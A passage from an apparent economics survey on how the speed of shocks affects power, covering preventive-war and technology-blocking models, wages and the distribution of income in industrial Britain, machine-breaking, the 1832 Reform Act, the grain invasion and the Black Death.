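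The condition is simpler for two very patient states disputing territory. War is certain if one side's chance of winning rises in a single period by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of the territory's value. Speed therefore matters in itself in this model. If each side's cost is 5 per cent, a 50-point shift in one year makes war certain, while the same shift at 5 points a year does not meet the condition.

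But the condition covers only the shift in power from one period to the next. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analysed shifts that unfold over any number of periods and found a condition that implies war in more cases. Slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, and the war may come only after a delay.

The territorial example shows why. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 a year and the incumbent's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 over ten years. By fighting now, the incumbent secures 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 of the territory's value. If it waits, the entrant can fight in year ten for 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 of what is then at stake, which is worth about 0.39 of today's value. Peace therefore leaves the incumbent at most 0.61, so it fights now, even though its chance of winning is falling by only 5 percentage points a year. If the shift takes thirty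 years, the entrant's most valuable threat is to fight after about eleven years. Peace can then leave the incumbent up to about 0.81, and war is no longer certain. Speed therefore still matters, but a ruler who gives enough weight to the future will go to war over a decline that takes ten years.

It is not clear how often real shifts are large enough. In earlier work, Powell suggested that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause war in this way, although realistic values are hard to choose for such a simple model. He considered the evidence strongest for legislatures, where a party can lose most of its power in one election. Rui de Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives in American states were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out single items of spending, when their hold on the legislature was weak. They were using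 their time in office to restrict their successors' spending. An incumbent that expects to lose power suddenly may also try to constrain its successors without using violence.

*Putin's Preventive War* applies the argument to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and to earlier cases such as China's intervention in Korea in 1950. Both sides in Powell's model know the odds exactly, but Russia's failure to take Kyiv shows that an incumbent can badly misjudge its chances. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) argue that the standard account also does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the six-period example, fighting solves it only because the winner takes everything for good. If a beaten entrant could recover within two periods, the incumbent would gain much less by striking first.

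### Rulers who keep a technology out

A ruler may instead prevent a shift by blocking the technology that would cause it, even though a ruler who taxes the economy should welcome anything that makes it richer. Many economists have blamed this blocking on producers whose profits the new technology would destroy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, replied that a group certain of keeping political power could tax the winners and come out ahead. A ruler who loses office can no longer tax the winners, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate him. Acemoglu and Robinson called this fear of losing office the political replacement effect.

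In their model, the ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, at a cost that varies randomly. The ruler's incumbency advantage, µ, raises the average cost. Adoption causes turbulence, for example by enriching a rival class or filling new industrial towns with discontented workers. A ruler who blocks the technology avoids this turbulence and has a larger advantage, γµ, where γ is greater than 1. But citizens have more reason to remove a ruler who blocks the technology, since any successor will adopt it.

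The chance of staying in power is ½ + µ after adoption and ½ + γµ − (α − 1) after blocking, and neither can go below 0 or above 1. Adoption also multiplies tax revenue by α, so the ruler adopts if

α(½ + µ) ≥ ½ + γµ − (α − 1)

With a technology that raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and γ = 2, the choices are as follows.

| Incumbency advantage µ | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Ruler's choice |
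|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| 0.2 | 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 | 0.80 | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 1.1 × 1 = 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

Only rulers with an intermediate advantage, with µ from about 0.17 to 0.41, block the technology. A ruler with no advantage adopts it to survive, and one whom nobody can remove adopts it because he has nothing to fear. Rulers are more tempted to block it when they gain more from office in other ways, such as from land worked by serfs.

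A foreign threat can reverse the decision. Suppose a rival power will overthrow the ruler with probability 0.12 if the country modernises and 0.20 if it does not. For the ruler with µ = 0.2, adopting is now worth 0.77 × 0.88 = 0.68 and blocking is worth 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Russia's rulers turned to industry after losing the Crimean War and Japan's did so under pressure from the Western powers.

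Their main evidence is the uneven industrialisation of Europe. On an index of industrial output per head that sets Britain in 1900 at 100, by 1913 Britain had reached 115 and Germany 85, but Austria-Hungary only 32 and Russia 20. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that Austria-Hungary's rulers came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the landed elites of Britain and, after about 1850, Germany were secure enough to tolerate industry. But they had no separate measure of how secure each elite felt, and they called their reading of the history speculative.

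The model does not include speed directly, but it does include the size of each step. Three improvements of 10 per cent multiply output by 1.1³ ≈ 1.33. If they arrive together, the ruler with µ = 0.2 adopts them, because adopting is worth 1.33 × 0.7 = 0.93 and blocking 0.57. If they arrive one at a time, the same ruler blocks the first. This gives some support to the popular view that gradual change is easier to resist. But if improvements accumulate, the ruler will give in at the second step, when adopting is worth 0.85 and blocking 0.69. A larger leap may also cause more turbulence, though the ruler would block the combined improvement only if adopting it cut the chance of staying in power to below about 43 per cent.

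### Testing for blocked technologies

Comin and Hobijn's study, which uses China's railways as an example, is the best statistical test of whether old industries block new technologies. In their model, an old industry can delay a new technology only if a few producers dominate the industry, because firms in a highly competitive industry earn too little to pay for political help.

Nobody has records of lobbying over two centuries, so Comin and Hobijn inferred its effect from the extra delay in adopting technologies that had an older competitor. Other problems in undemocratic countries, such as poverty or poor schools, might slow the adoption of every technology, but they would hardly explain this extra delay. The extra delay also appeared under military rule.

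Japan between 1932 and 1945 illustrates the mechanism. The military government let established cotton spinners restrict output and imposed tighter limits on the newest spindles than on old ones. Domestic telecommunications firms won restrictions on foreign investment, which had brought in better telephone equipment. Japan had caught up with France in telephones per head just before the military took over, but it then fell behind and did not catch up again until 1960. Japan was also at war for much of the period, so lobbying is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

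This evidence supports the view that incumbents slow down technologies that threaten them, but it does not test Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation. The incumbents in Comin and Hobijn's model are producers protecting their profits, whom Acemoglu and Robinson consider less important than rulers protecting their office. The study also does not examine whether moderately secure rulers block more than very weak or very strong ones. Testing that would require a measure of how secure each ruler was before the decision on the technology. In addition, the sample consists mostly of today's rich countries, where blocking eventually failed.

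### What the models predict about different shocks

The three models give different answers because their authors allow incumbents to do different things.

| | Franchise model | Powell's model | Blocking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brief change** | Elite gives up the vote | Whoever is briefly strong may fight | A passing foreign threat can force adoption |
| **Lasting change** | Elite pays transfers and keeps power | Incumbent may fight before it weakens | Ruler blocks, and so do later rulers in the same position |
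| **Foreseen** | Elite may redistribute early | Incumbent may strike first | Ruler can block in time |
| **Unforeseen** | Elite concedes when the threat appears | Entrant gains most | Ruler has no chance to block |
| **If power moves** | Many people share it | The winner takes all of it | A new ruler levies the same taxes |

As the last row shows, a shock spreads power more widely only in the franchise model. In the blocking model, citizens can replace one ruler after another, but each successor will tax them as heavily as possible.

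The franchise model's generous outcome depends on the elite having no army. The elite can pay the poor or share power, but it cannot arrest organisers or fire on crowds. If it could, and saw a brief threat coming, it would be in the position of Powell's incumbent and might well strike first. The model also assumes that the vote, once granted, can't be taken away. In a 2001 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson dropped that assumption and let the rich stage coups. As Powell explains, an economic slump then gives the rich the same kind of brief opportunity that it gave the poor. A democratic majority would like to buy off the rich with low taxes, but it can't promise to keep taxes low once the slump is over. Under some conditions the country swings back and forth between democracy and dictatorship, and each brief shock changes who rules only temporarily.

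The franchise model also treats the poor as a single player. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that successful rebels can exclude anyone who stayed at home from the rewards, which gives everyone a reason to join. They set aside the possibility that people stay at home because they expect others to do the same. This omission is serious when a shock is sudden, because strangers need time to learn whether others will act. An opportunity that lasts one harvest may end before the poor can use it, while landowners who already meet in parliament can respond within a week.

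## Historical statistics: wages and power in industrial Britain

Britain was the first country to industrialise, and its records of wages, rents, riots and elections let historians follow one technological transformation for more than a century. Friedrich Engels, whose family part-owned a cotton mill near Manchester, wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Economists who worry about automation often cite the same decades as a warning.

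Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. The gap was widest in the first three decades of the nineteenth century.

| Period | Growth of output per worker (% a year) | Growth of real wages (% a year) |
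|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

The annual return on capital rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half and did not fully recover until around 1900. Capital's share rose from 20 per cent to more than 40.

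### Why wages lagged

Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. The new techniques required machines and mills, as well as houses and streets for the people who moved to work there. Employers could seldom use more workers in place of equipment. Allen estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, so if wages rose by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, firms would increase capital per worker by only about 2 per cent.

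In Allen's model, an invention works as if it had added workers, because each person can now do more. If the stock of capital does not grow as well, more effective labour has to share the same equipment. Equipment becomes scarcer, and its owners can charge more for it. A simplified version of the model, which leaves out land, shows how strong the effect can be:

Y = [0.25K⁻⁴ + 0.75(AL)⁻⁴]^(−1/4)

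Here Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is how effective each worker is. If K, L and A all start at 1, workers receive 75 per cent of income. If an invention then raises A by 10 per cent, output rises by 7 per cent, but the capital owners' share rises from 25 to 33 per cent and wages fall by 4 per cent. If capital then also grows by 10 per cent, the shares return to 75 and 25, and wages end up 10 per cent above their starting level.

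Capital grew because the rich saved. Allen estimated that capitalists saved about 20 per cent of their profits and landowners about 14 per cent of their rents, while workers on average saved nothing. Higher profits therefore led to more investment, which rose from about 6 per cent of national income in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By mid-century the capital stock had caught up with the technology, and wages began to grow with productivity.

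Speed matters in this account because wages would rise the whole time if the same 10 per cent improvement arrived slowly enough for saving to keep pace. Population growth also strained saving, since more people need more houses and tools. When Allen simulated the period without population growth, the lag in wages almost disappeared. When he instead held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, there was no growth and no rise in inequality.

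Allen fitted the model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it also reproduced the timing of the changes in between. This is reasonable support for the mechanism, but it doesn't rule out the older explanations that bad harvests, the wars with France and the Corn Laws' taxes on imported grain kept food expensive. Allen suggested that the Corn Laws might be incidental because the model works without them, but a model can fit the record even if it omits a real cause.

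### The dispute over the figures

Estimates of the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 vary widely. Charles Feinstein's figure is the 12 per cent that Allen quoted, and Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18 per cent. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's series gives 35 per cent, and Gregory Clark's gives 46.5 per cent. Crafts (2020), who collected these estimates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, also corrected the rise in output per worker from 46 per cent to 39. If Clark is right about wages, they rose faster than output per worker, and there was no pause over the period as a whole.

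Allen replied that Clark's results came from a new price index that was worse than Feinstein's in some respects, and that even this index showed a pause, though a milder one. Crafts used Allen's wage data but reached a different conclusion about who gained because he measured wages against different prices.

Suppose a week's wage buys either 20 loaves of bread or 20 yards of cotton cloth. Cloth then halves in price while bread stays the same. A worker who spends everything on bread is no better off, but the mill owner must now sell twice as much cloth to pay the same wage. The worker's standard of living therefore depends on the price of bread, while the division of income between worker and owner depends on the price of cloth. Something similar happened in Britain, where the price of manufactured exports fell steeply while food stayed expensive. Allen had to use the cost of living to measure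 both living standards and the division of income. By 2020 Crafts could use annual estimates of the prices of everything Britain produced.

Between 1800 and 1840, wages rose by 16 per cent relative to the cost of living but by 34 per cent relative to the prices of British output. Output per worker rose by 26 per cent. Crafts started from a labour share of 55.8 per cent in 1800, so the share in 1840 was 55.8 × 1.34 / 1.26, or about 59 per cent. Using the 16 per cent figure instead would give about 51 per cent.

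| Estimate (% of national income) | Labour, 1800 | Labour, 1840 | Profits, 1800 | Profits, 1840 | Land rent, 1800 | Land rent, 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 55.8 | 49.0 | 25.9 | 38.5 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Crafts | 55.8 | 59.2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Clark | 57.7 | 64.5 | 24.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 | 10.8 |

Crafts concluded that economists looking for a case in which technology greatly reduced labour's share "must look elsewhere". On his figures, profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, while land rents fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent and labour's share hardly changed. Power shifted within the propertied class, from landowners to owners of capital, which Engels's contrast between masters and workers leaves out.

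*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) questioned the wage data. Most historians had estimated annual incomes by multiplying a day's pay by 250, although nobody knew how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf instead collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year. These incomes tracked national output much more closely than the day-wage estimates did. By this measure, labour's share of income fell below 60 per cent in early industrialisation and then recovered to 65 per cent.

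The same evidence suggests that a day labourer during the Industrial Revolution had to work well over 300 days a year to earn as much as a man on an annual contract. This estimate assumes that men could move easily between the two kinds of work. If men on annual contracts accepted lower pay in return for security, day labourers needed even more days to earn a typical worker's income. A labourer who went from 250 days a year to 300 at the same daily rate would earn 20 per cent more, but only by giving up 50 days of free time.

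In most of these series, living standards grew slowly until about 1830, but it is doubtful that owners took a much larger share of national income from workers.

### A gradual revolution with sudden collapses

For the country as a whole, the Industrial Revolution was a slow shock. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. Crafts and Knick Harley later lowered the growth estimates substantially, and the series that Crafts used in 2020 gives only 0.31 per cent a year for those decades. *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) describes a gradual acceleration, not a "take-off". The Economics Observatory does use that term, but for the years from about 1820, well after the first factories.

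One reason is that the famous inventions affected few people at first. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13 per cent of workers. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam added only about 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution came after 1850. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places.

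Cotton spinning changed much faster. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours of work. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, it took 2,000 hours with the spinning machines of 1780 and 300 with those of about 1795.

Yet resistance to the spinning machines largely ended after the riots of 1779. Cheap yarn had created a huge demand for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home. Hand spinners were mostly women, whose losses left fewer traces in petitions and wage records, so the transition was probably harder than it looks. Still, the very rapid shock in spinning caused less unrest than the slower one that followed in weaving, because there was other work.

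### The handloom weavers

The boom drew people into weaving, and the number of weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. A weaver earned about 75 old pence a week in 1770, 276 in the peak year of 1805, 99 in 1820 and 75 again in 1830. In the good years weavers reportedly worked four days a week. By the 1830s many worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

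A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers had a reason to exaggerate because they were petitioning for help, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse mainly to the power loom, but the dates only partly fit. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, when more than 200,000 people wove by hand, and the early machines were hardly faster than a handloom. Yet average pay across the cotton industry had already fallen from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 150 in 1815, while factory wages stayed about the same. Much of the early fall must therefore have had other causes, most likely the crowding of workers into the trade and the disruption of commerce by war. Power looms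 became decisive in the 1820s. By the middle of that decade each could do the work of seven or eight handlooms, and their number rose from 14,150 in 1820 to at least 100,000 by 1833.

Handloom weavers had few other jobs open to them. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and factory employers preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Many weavers also refused factory work when they could get it. Acemoglu and Johnson draw here on E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), which describes families working together at home, talking and singing, and eating when they chose. Weavers who took factory jobs sold their time instead of cloth, gave up control of their hours and had to obey a foreman.

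Wage statistics do not measure this loss of control, which was itself a loss of power and also made it harder for workers to bargain over pay. Factory owners in the same district agreed not to hire anyone who had left another owner's mill. Workers who made similar agreements broke the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, which the authorities did not enforce against employers.

The weavers may have changed the mind of David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the time. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* accepting that it could. By then he had sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief and heard years of complaints from the cotton districts. Nobody has found a passage in which Ricardo gives the weavers as his reason, so the link is an inference.

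### Machine-breaking

Some workers attacked the machines. The best known are the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north who began smashing knitting frames in 1811. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence the following year. The largest wave of unrest came two decades later in the countryside, where farm labourers rioted in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. Between 1830 and 1832 they burned barns, attacked officials and destroyed threshing machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

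Labourers threshed grain by hand, using flails to separate it from its husks, and this work could provide half of their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) mapped the machines using farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers. The probability of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes where they found a machine, compared with 13.6 per cent where they found none.

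Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by their soil, which farmers could not choose. Heavy clay suits wheat, the only crop that early machines could thresh at a profit. By this method, each machine led to about 6.5 additional riots, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The lower figure is probably too low because newspapers recorded only some of the machines, but the higher one is hard to take at face value because labourers in wheat districts may also have had other grievances. Both methods found that machines increased the number of riots.

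The technology behind these sudden riots arrived gradually. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and it spread slowly until about 1810, when it became cheaper and more reliable. A poor harvest and news of revolution in France and Belgium preceded the outbreak. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared the outbreak to a wildfire, arguing that there will always be a spark and that what needs explaining is why conditions allowed it to spread. Enclosure contributed to those conditions. Machines led to more riots in places where labourers had lost their common land, and there were fewer riots near industrial towns, where people could find other work.

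The government sent in the army, and courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which they later commuted. But an earlier working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas where labourers had rioted. If that is right, people without a vote or a union could still slow a technology after it had begun to hurt them.

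### The Reform Act of 1832

The Parliament that faced these riots represented landowners. Almost every English constituency elected two members, and the boundaries had hardly changed in two centuries. At most 3 per cent of the population could vote. Landowners controlled many small boroughs outright, while Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds had no members of their own. When weavers petitioned for help with wages and got none, many of them began to demand parliamentary reform instead. In August 1819, about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform. Cavalry charged the crowd in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, and Parliament responded by tightening restrictions on public meetings.

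Twelve years later the result was different. Earl Grey's Whig party formed a government in November 1830 and introduced a reform bill, which passed a Commons vote by 302 to 301. Grey then called an election that was in effect a referendum on the bill. The Swing riots had peaked between this election and the previous one, so Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (2015), could examine whether the riots had changed votes. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the results of the two elections.

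Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards reform. On the simplest estimate, the riots account for about half of the reformers' gains. The unrest had spread along the roads from Kent, where it began, so Aidt and Franck also predicted the number of riots from the travel time to the Kent village of Sevenoaks. The effect they estimated this way was large enough to explain all of the gains. Places close to Sevenoaks are also close to London, and political news may have reached them sooner. But if these places had always leaned towards reform, the riots would also predict the results of the 1830 election, and they do not.

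Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied the vote that the bill won by a majority of one. Violence in towns had some influence on members, but violence in the countryside had none. Peaceful campaigning mattered, and so did self-interest, since members from counties that stood to gain seats were more likely to support the bill. *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, an earlier study by Aidt and Franck, found only limited support for the view that economic modernisation itself produced the reform.

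This is some of the best evidence that a brief threat can lead an elite to share power, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's franchise model. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report similar results for other European countries in the nineteenth century in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. However, the rioters did not get the vote, which fits the model badly. The Act gave it to householders in towns whose property was worth at least £10 a year and to tenants in the counties who paid at least £50 in rent. Farm labourers and most factory workers met neither requirement.

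The labourers' sudden threat to the old order had moved power to the middle class. In 1834 the new Parliament passed a Poor Law that tried to end relief outside the workhouse for able-bodied people, so the labourers faced a harsher regime than before.

### Chartism, the Corn Laws and the unions

Working people had campaigned for reform in 1832 and resented the outcome. From 1838 the Chartists demanded a vote for every man, a secret ballot, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for members of Parliament and an end to the property requirement for members. More than three million people signed their 1842 petition. Parliament rejected it, as well as the petitions of 1839 and 1848. The threat was at least as widespread as in 1830, but the middle class now had seats and votes to protect and mostly sided with the authorities. Five of the six demands eventually became law, the last of them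 in 1918.

Manufacturers used their new position against the landowners. The Anti-Corn Law League, based in Manchester, campaigned for cheap imported grain, and in 1846 the Conservative prime minister Robert Peel repealed the Corn Laws against the wishes of most of his party. Famine in Ireland hastened the decision. Repeal was a clear political defeat for landowners, but it did them little immediate economic harm because grain prices did not collapse until the 1870s.

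Landowners also kept most of their wealth. In *Men of Property* (1981), the historian W. D. Rubinstein studied the largest British fortunes, mainly through probate records, which value the property people leave when they die. He found that landowners made up more than half of the very rich until about 1880. Among the others, merchants and bankers in London outnumbered northern manufacturers. Probate valuations left out land until 1898, so Rubinstein estimated landed fortunes from rents, and rich businessmen may have given away property before they died. His ranking is therefore somewhat uncertain, but few historians dispute that great landed wealth survived industrialisation for a long time.

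Rents fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent of national income between 1770 and 1860. But on Crafts's growth rates, national income grew to about four and a half times its initial level over the same period, so total rents rose by about three quarters (4.55 × 8.5 / 21.8 ≈ 1.8). Some landowners also owned coal mines or the land under growing towns. Landowners were becoming richer even as industrialists gained on them. For decades after 1832, landowners and their relatives continued to fill most cabinets and a large part of the Commons.

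Workers gained formal power later and in stages. Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, but until 1875 a worker could go to prison for breaking a contract, while an employer could only be sued. The Reform Act of 1867 gave the vote to many working men in towns, and the Ballot Act of 1872 made voting secret. An Act of 1884 extended the wider franchise to the countryside, after which about 60 per cent of men could vote. Laws of 1871 and 1875 protected union funds and made peaceful strikes and picketing lawful.

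To explain why the pause in wages ended, Acemoglu and Johnson stress unions, votes and the new kinds of work created by industries such as railways. But real wages were growing steadily by the 1840s, a generation before most of the laws that strengthened unions and widened the franchise. Capital accumulation, new kinds of work or both must therefore explain the first part of the recovery. After 1870, wages grew faster than output per worker. Cheap imported food contributed to this, and stronger unions and a wider franchise may have too.

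### Speed and its rivals

Much else changed in these decades besides technology. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815. Population growth accelerated from about 0.4 per cent a year before 1770 to 1.1 per cent over the next fifty years. Crafts calculated that in earlier times such an increase in population would have cut real wages by about a quarter. By that standard, even a small rise in wages was a good result, and the period's disappointing wages are weak evidence about the effects of the speed of invention.

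Comparing trades within Britain avoids some of these problems, because the trades shared the same wars, harvests and government. The comparison gives little support to the idea that speed alone determined who lost power. Hand spinning disappeared fastest, but its loss caused the least lasting resistance, while threshing machines spread slowly and contributed to the largest wave of riots. Both the farm labourers and the handloom weavers lacked other work. Speed may still have mattered indirectly, since a slower decline would have let older weavers retire while their children learned other trades.

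In national politics, slow and sudden changes were too closely connected to separate. Industrial towns had been growing for half a century before they received parliamentary seats, and without that growth the Whigs would have had far fewer manufacturers to enfranchise. The crisis of 1830–32 affected when manufacturers gained the vote and on what terms. Germany and Japan industrialised faster than Britain, but they are imperfect comparisons because they could import machines and methods that British firms had spent decades improving, and their rulers had seen what had happened to British landowners.

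## Natural experiments: what sudden shocks did to elites

In a natural experiment, researchers compare places or families that a shock happened to hit with similar ones it spared. Economists cannot do this for British industrialisation, which reached every county in some form, but they can for several other shocks to elites.

The usual calculation is known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among those hit) − (change among those spared)

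If rents fall by 30 per cent on exposed estates and by 10 per cent on the rest, the estimated effect of the shock is a fall of 20 percentage points. This estimate is right only if rents in both groups would have followed the same trend without the shock, so researchers check whether they did before it. The groups can be places or families, and the choice matters because a family can leave a ruined place.

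### Cheap grain and British landowners

Railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies to Europe in the second half of the nineteenth century. British landowners had lost the protection of the Corn Laws in 1846, and many of them lived on rents from wheat land. As late as 1876, estates of more than 1,000 acres covered about 80 per cent of Great Britain.

The grain invasion, as historians call this episode, was a slow shock. Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024) report in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* that transatlantic freight rates fell by about 1.5 per cent a year from around 1840. The price of wheat relative to meat, wool and other pastoral products was on average 37 per cent lower in 1871–1901 than in 1815–46, which works out at less than 1 per cent a year.

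Soil and climate make the dry, low-lying east of England better for wheat and the wetter, hillier west better for grass. Heblich and colleagues used census and property-tax records for more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales to compare those above the median for wheat suitability with those below it. Population followed the same trend in both groups during the first half of the nineteenth century. By 1901 it was about 18 per cent lower in the wheat parishes relative to the others, and the rental value of land and buildings was about 24 per cent lower.

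These figures measure the gap between two groups of parishes, so anyone who moved from a wheat parish to a grazing parish counts twice. If 10 in every 100 people left a wheat parish for a grazing parish of the same size, the wheat parish would lose 10 per cent of its people but end up 18 per cent smaller than the grazing parish (1 − 90/110).

The weakest assumption is that nothing else specifically affected the wheat districts after 1846. New farm machinery is the obvious alternative explanation, because wheat needed much more labour than sheep did. Heblich and colleagues reply that better machines should have encouraged farmers to plant more grain. Instead, cereal acreage fell by 29 per cent between 1871 and 1901, and permanent pasture expanded by 35 per cent.

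Some landowners gained from the fall in grain prices. Heblich and colleagues isolated its effect in a model and estimated that rents fell by up to 10 per cent on the best wheat land and rose by up to 10 per cent where wheat grew badly. A landowner in Lincolnshire could be in serious trouble while one in Cheshire, a dairy county, did fairly well.

How much landowners lost also depended on the political power they already had. O'Rourke (1997) calculated in *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913* that cheap grain lowered rents throughout Europe, but tariffs raised them again. Germany's landed nobility helped secure a grain tariff in 1879. British landowners still filled much of the cabinet, but they could not have taxed bread without losing urban voters. In *Trade shocks, labour markets and migration in the First Globalisation*, Bräuer and Kersting found that the grain shock reduced employment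 and total income in Prussia but did not lead to political polarisation. They attribute the lack of polarisation to people moving away.

### Fortunes kept and influence lost

The British aristocracy's wealth survived the fall in land values. For *A Reconsideration of the Economic Decline of the British Aristocracy 1858-2018*, Bond and Morton collected the probate valuations of 3,074 hereditary peers. Farmland lost almost two thirds of its value between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet peers' wealth grew in real terms. It began to decline only among those who inherited after the First World War, when the top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40 per cent. Bond and Morton found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland.

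That finding is weaker than it sounds, because the valuations leave out settled land, which a family's legal arrangements kept from being freely sold or given away. Most of the land on the great estates was settled, so the records show only that the peers' other wealth held up. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier article on the same data, raises another difficulty. Between the wars, governments gave peerages to businessmen who were much richer than the older landed peers, and these newcomers raised the average enough to hide a decline among the rest.

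Families had time to adapt. Rothery (2007), in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870-1935*, found that lesser landowners in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire maintained their personal wealth by moving it out of land into safer investments. Some aristocrats married American heiresses with large dowries, because the British landed families they had traditionally married into were losing income too. Taylor, in *Do you think she would’ve been happy with a fortune hunter?*, cites an estimate that such matches made up 10 per cent of marriages by male aristocrats between 1870 and 1914. Both responses fit the popular claim that incumbents survive slow shocks by adapting.

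British aristocrats still lost political power in the same decades. In 1909 the House of Lords, where hereditary peers sat by right, rejected a budget that would have taxed land and high incomes. The Liberal government stayed in office through two elections, and the Parliament Act of 1911 then replaced the Lords' veto over most bills with a power to delay them. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* attributes much of the aristocracy's loss of influence to such restrictions and to new political parties. Cheap grain may have weakened landowners' hold on their tenants, but it was probably not the main cause, since most of the peers who lost their veto were still rich.

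### The Black Death

The Black Death came much faster, killing between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1347 to 1352. Land was suddenly plentiful and workers were scarce, which gave peasants a bargaining advantage over their lords.

English lords tried to cancel that advantage by law. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 fixed wages at their pre-plague level and obliged people to accept work at that rate. Courts punished thousands of workers, but any lord with empty farms could gain by offering better terms to a neighbour's tenants. By the mid-fifteenth century a day's wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague, and by about 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England. In 1496, by contrast, Polish nobles restricted peasants' right to leave their villages. In 1520 they imposed a minimum of one day's unpaid work a week, and they later demanded much more.

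After the Black Death, serfdom declined in western Europe but tightened in the east. This is the standard example of small initial differences sending societies in opposite directions, but it is a poor natural experiment. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* (Izdebski et al., 2022) used pollen from 261 sites to see where farming had collapsed, and found sharp declines in parts of Scandinavia, France and western Germany but little sign of one in Poland or the Baltic region. The east may simply have had a milder plague. Polish serfdom also tightened more than a century after the plague, when western demand for grain was making forced labour more profitable.

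A comparison within one region is more convincing. In *Pandemics and Political Development*, Gingerich and Vogler (2021) used records of outbreaks in towns to estimate how severely the plague struck different parts of Germany. The hardest-hit places later had more equal landholdings and gave fewer votes to conservative parties in the 1871 elections. The weakest assumption is that trade doesn't explain this pattern. Merchants carried the plague along the main trade routes, and towns on those routes may have been freer and more commercial to begin with. Gingerich and Vogler controlled for such differences, but medieval records allow only rough controls.

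If the result is right, a five-year shock influenced politics for five centuries. But labour stayed scarce for far longer than five years. Plague kept returning, and England did not regain its 1348 population until the seventeenth century. English lords could not wait out the shortage, as they might have done after a single bad epidemic.

### Reform by a foreign army

French armies occupied the west bank of the Rhine in the 1790s, and Napoleon later controlled much of northern and western Germany. The French and their client rulers abolished guilds, took away nobles' legal privileges and introduced a civil code that made everyone equal before the law. Within a few years, guild masters and nobles lost legal power that no local movement had been strong enough to take from them.

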